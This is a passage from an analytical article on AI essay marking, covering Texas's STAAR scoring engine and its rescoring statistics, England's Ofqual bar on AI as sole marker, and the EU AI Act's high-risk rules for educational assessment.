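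The engine was first trained on trial answers, including 3,000 that people had marked twice. According to the Texas Education Agency's technical report, a contractor retrained it on answers from the live test a few days after the test closed, then used the new version to mark everything again. Two human readers each give an essay up to 3 points for ideas and 2 for conventions such as grammar. The engine combines the results of two models, one trained on the first readers' marks and the other on the second readers'.

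The retraining samples consisted mostly of answers on which the two readers had agreed, so the answers, including those held back to test the engine, were easier to score than usual. The grade 10 essay sample had 2,515 answers, of which 376 were for testing.

People mark an answer for one of three reasons:

- The system picked it at random, as it does with about a tenth of answers.
- The engine found something unusual, such as many words that were not in its training set.
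- The engine had low confidence in its mark.

In spring 2024 these routes together sent 28% of answers to people. The markers do not see the engine's mark, which prevents anchoring, and their own mark becomes the final one, although news reports often describe this as "review". The other 72% keep the engine's marks unless somebody asks for a rescore, or the state finds a fault and marks the answers again.

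The confidence measure comes from a separate model that predicts whether the engine's mark will match the final human mark. The engine agreed with markers much less often on the answers this model flagged, so the model does find difficult answers. But it can't find answers on which the engine and a marker would make the same mistake.

### The dispute over zeros

When the engine first marked STAAR tests, in December 2023, the number of zeros on the writing questions surged. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports that critics blamed the engine, while officials pointed to other causes, including the large number of students who were resitting. Comparing the number of zeros with earlier years can't settle this, because a harsh engine and a weaker group of students would both produce more zeros.

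The results from spring 2024 are more informative, because people marked a random sample without seeing the engine's marks. The tests had eight essay questions, one for each grade from 3 to 10. The engine's average mark for ideas was slightly higher than the human average on seven of them. Its average mark for conventions was higher on four and lower on four. These results show no sign that the engine was harsh in general, though they come from different tests from the ones that started the dispute.

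However, this comparison leaves out many essays that scored zero. The system automatically gives zero to essays with fewer than nine words and to essays in which at least 80% of the text matches the reading passage, the question or the directions. It also gives zero to blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know", answers mostly in Spanish and text copied over and over. In spring 2024, the system gave zero to about 10% of all essays under these rules, or roughly 320,000, and to almost 16% of essays in grade 3. The system applies the rules before it draws the random sample, so no person marks these essays in the routine checks.

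Most of them probably deserve zero, since few children can make an argument in eight words. The rule about copying is less certain, because a nine-year-old might quote at length and then add two good sentences of her own. The state could check by having people mark a few hundred of these essays each year.

### What the rescoring requests show

A school district can ask the state to have a person re-mark an answer, on its own behalf or a parent's. Menchaca reports 2,758 requests about the reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. In 2026 the state raised more than 13,300 reading scores as a result. The engine had given 58% of the original marks and people the other 42%.

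Dividing 13,300 by 64,489 gives about 21%, and dividing it by the 9.7 million answers in 2024 gives about 0.14%. Neither is the engine's error rate, because the first figure covers only answers that districts chose because they expected a higher mark, and the second would be the error rate only if every answer that nobody questioned was marked correctly.

The first figure depends heavily on who requests a review, as the change since 2025 shows. Requests nearly tripled but the number of raised scores only doubled, so the rate fell from about 31 raised scores per 100 requests to 21. Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the growth in requests to greater awareness among superintendents. If districts sent in their most doubtful marks first and less doubtful ones later, the rate would fall even if the engine had not improved.

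A count of raised scores also doesn't show how many marks were too high. Suppose an engine marks 1,000 answers, giving 100 of them one mark too few and another 100 one mark too many, so that its errors cancel out on average. A district requests rescoring of 300 answers that look under-marked, of which 60 were in fact marked too low and 10 too high. The state raises 60 scores and reports that one request in five succeeded. That figure leaves out the ten generous marks, whether the state lowers them or lets them stand. Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the official description of the process, states that a score may change but doesn't specify a direction.

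Ordinary disagreement between human markers could produce many of the rises. On two-point reading questions in spring 2024, two markers gave the same mark to 68% to 84% of answers. So even if people had given all the original marks, a second person marking a random sample of answers would change 16% to 32% of the marks, about half of them upwards. If a district sends in only answers that scored zero, every change will be a rise.

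The split of 58% to 42% also doesn't show whether the engine or people mark more accurately. People mark only about a quarter of the answers, so their marks were raised at roughly twice the rate of the engine's, but the system sends them the hardest answers. A fair comparison would need to account for this and for the number of requests about each kind of mark.

A rescore can show whether the engine and a human agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right,'" Texas appeals judge Scott Brister wrote in a 2025 opinion quoted in Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. He was responding to Dallas's results, in which about a third of the tests sent for rescoring that year had received higher scores. His logic was correct, though the state treats the second score as right whenever it is higher.

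### What a random blind re-mark would show

Texas already has part of the evidence it needs, because people mark a random tenth of the eligible answers without seeing the engine's marks. In spring 2024, averaged across the questions, the engine gave the same mark as people on 87% of short answers, while two people agreed with each other on 85%. Essays are scored from 0 to 6 for ideas by adding two readers' points. The engine's mark differed from the human total by at least two points on 7% to 13% of essays, depending on the grade level.

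These figures are much better evidence about the engine than the rescoring requests, but they need adjustment. The engine had trained on part of the sample, which raises its measured agreement. The sample also includes answers on which the engine had low confidence, which probably lowers agreement, but people would have marked those answers anyway. To assess the marks that students actually receive from the engine, the state should report agreement only on answers that went to a person solely because they were in the sample.

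Measuring agreement still doesn't show which mark was right. To find out, the state could take 2,000 answers from the random tenth, each of which already has a mark from the engine and one from a person. Three experts would mark each answer without seeing the earlier marks, and the average of their marks would be the standard. The state would then count how often the engine and the first human marker each gave marks that were too low, and how often too high. It would do the same for a separate sample of automatic zeros.

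If the engine marked 10% of answers too low, a sample of this size would estimate that share to within about 1.3 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. If it also marked 10% too high, its marking would be imprecise but not harsh, and raising marks only on request would favour the districts that ask. If it marked only 3% too high, students would have a real grievance. If the first markers showed the same pattern, returning to human marking would not help, and the state should review its rubric or its training.

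### School ratings, fees and the state's defence

Texas grades its schools and districts from A to F, partly on test results. According to *STAAR and AI*, a guide from ESC Region 13, one of the state's regional education service centres, a score raised by rescoring counts towards the school's rating only if the request was made on time. Otherwise, it counts only for the student. The school pays $50 for each request that doesn't change the score.

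At the 2026 success rate, a district that paid this charge for every unsuccessful request would spend about $190 for each score it raised. A district with money and a rating just below a boundary has good reason to pay, while a poor district with the same marking errors may be unable to afford it. Appeals could therefore make ratings less comparable across districts, even if every correction were right.

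A 2026 review, separate from the rescoring requests, did change some ratings. *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that about 27,200 students gained credit when experts re-marked "text entry" answers, in which students type a number, a word or a phrase. The engine had marked none of these answers. Nine schools and five districts got a better grade, and one middle school in Galveston went from a D to a score of 75. The review was part of an annual check on more than 1.6 million exams, so the share that gained credit, 1.7%, does not depend on which districts complained.

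The state defends the engine mainly on practical grounds. Its spokesperson, Jake Kobersky, told Menchaca that having people mark all the essays would cost more, require four to five times as many markers and delay results. Officials also stress that the engine is not generative AI and does not learn from one answer to the next, though it does learn from a batch of live answers when the contractor retrains it. The agency told the Austin Chronicle that it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores all the affected answers if an engine does not match human marking well enough.

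Saving money is a legitimate reason to use an engine, but it does not address the complaint that some marks are wrong. Spending a small part of the savings on the study of 2,000 answers would do more to address it. Stephanie Elizalde, the superintendent in Dallas, wants changes that would give districts and families confidence in the engine, but she has not demanded that the state abandon it.

### England's bar on AI as the sole marker

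Texas's system would not be allowed in England's regulated qualifications, because the engine alone decides most of the marks. Ofqual told exam boards in September 2023 that using AI as a sole marker breaks its rules, which require human judgement in marking decisions (Ofqual, 2024). It is also being cautious because bias, inaccuracy or a lack of transparency could make marks unfair. Ofqual regulates about 240 organisations, which together issue some 11 million certificates a year.

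The first reason is that the rules define an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", according to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*. Because an assessor must be a person, a board with a perfect engine would still need Ofqual to change the rule. Better evidence could, however, address the second reason.

Williamson's working paper of January 2026 leaves the bar in place but treats the underlying question as open. Drawing on the validity frameworks described earlier, she thinks there are principled arguments for accepting AI marks in high-stakes exams under the right conditions. But she thinks current evidence does not support a general case, so a board would need evidence about its own qualification, students and question types. One of Ofqual's conditions requires a mark to take account of all the admissible evidence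 in a student's answer. Williamson notes that with a language model, a board can't assume the mark reflects more than the first half. A board could test this by replacing the second half of some essays with something much worse.

She also leaves open how much human involvement is enough. People could read every script, read a sample, or only watch the statistics for signs of trouble. Watching the statistics would be far cheaper, but a student whose script nobody has read would probably not regard that as human judgement.

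Some philosophers think that rules like Ofqual's hold machines to an unfair standard, because nobody can directly inspect a human marker's reasoning either. Williamson cites a reply from the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, who argues that institutions surround fallible people with procedures designed to catch their errors. In exams, these include training, standardisation and monitoring. This is a good reply, but it supports requiring similar procedures for engines more than it supports a permanent bar. A board can monitor an engine too, and can have it mark the same script a hundred times, which would be impractical with a human marker.

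Public trust is another reason for Ofqual to be cautious. Williamson cites Newton's observation that people tolerate random marking errors better than bias, because bias undermines the idea that exams distribute opportunities fairly. An engine that makes fewer errors than human markers could therefore damage confidence in the results more if its errors repeatedly disadvantage the same kind of student.

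Ofqual updated its AI policy on 16 July 2026 to put new emphasis on safe innovation and growth, but said its regulatory approach "remains the same" in a notice reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. RM, a company that is adding AI marking to its exam software, says in *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* that some countries want to move faster than Ofqual's requirements seem to allow.

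The e-Assessment Association, a professional body whose members include exam boards and technology companies, argues in *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* that AI's place in assessment is no longer in question. Because human markers tire and drift, it says, AI should be judged on whether it makes the whole process more accurate and fair, not on whether it is perfect. It cites a project with more than 91% agreement with moderated marks across tens of thousands of answers, in which lower-confidence answers were sent to people.

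The argument about human error is sound, but the 91%, like CoGrader's 98.3%, means little without the mark scale. The figure also depends on whether it includes the answers sent to human markers. Suppose an engine agrees with the moderated marks on 80% of all answers, but on only 40% of the fifth with the lowest confidence scores. Leaving out that fifth would raise agreement to 90%. The design would also breach Ofqual's bar on using AI as the sole marker if no person marked the high-confidence answers.

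### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, but it does not bar them from deciding marks. The classification applies at every level of education, including when the results are used to steer a student's learning. A tool that grades classroom work can therefore fall under the same rules as one that marks a final exam.

The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use relevant and sufficiently representative data, look for bias, keep technical documentation and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act mentions *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and requires that overseers be able to disregard or override a result. A school or exam board that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary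 competence, training and authority.

Some systems are exempt from these rules if they do not materially influence a decision. The Act's preamble gives the example of software that checks, after grading, whether a teacher has departed from her usual pattern. An engine used only to check markers' work, the use that Ofqual favours, might therefore be exempt from the high-risk requirements.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for these duties, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. A student whom a decision significantly affects will then also have the right to a clear explanation of the part the system played in it, which matters for appeals. A prompted language model's own account of why it gave a mark would not be a safe basis for that explanation.

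### Evidence of validity or only oversight

| | Who can decide the mark | What evidence the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | The engine alone, for most answers | Agreement with markers and a similar distribution of marks |
| England | A person has to take part | Accurate and consistent use of the qualification's criteria, with no separate standard of proof for engines |
| EU, from December 2027 | The engine, with human oversight | Documented accuracy, suitable data and checks for bias |

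Texas requires evidence only about scoring. On each question, its engine must agree with human scorers about as often as they agree with one another. An engine that reached that level of agreement by counting commas would still meet the requirement.

England makes the broadest demand of the three, requiring exam boards to offer valid qualifications, whoever marks them. Its specific rule about AI, however, concerns oversight. A board could satisfy that rule by having a tired marker approve the engine's marks, although Ofqual could still object that the criteria had not been applied accurately. Williamson describes fuller evidence, but this is guidance for thinking about future policy, and no board has to produce that evidence before using an engine to check markers.

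Besides human oversight, the EU AI Act requires developers to document how accurate their systems are. But it does not define accuracy for an essay mark, and developers are likely to measure it against human marks. Developers of educational systems also normally assess for themselves whether they have met the requirements. A developer could truthfully report high agreement with human marks without showing that its system's marks reflect students' ability to argue.

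Human review can't fill this gap, because a reviewer sees one essay at a time. Detecting a penalty that falls on everyone who writes in a particular style requires comparing the engine's scores for many such essays with a standard independent of the engine.
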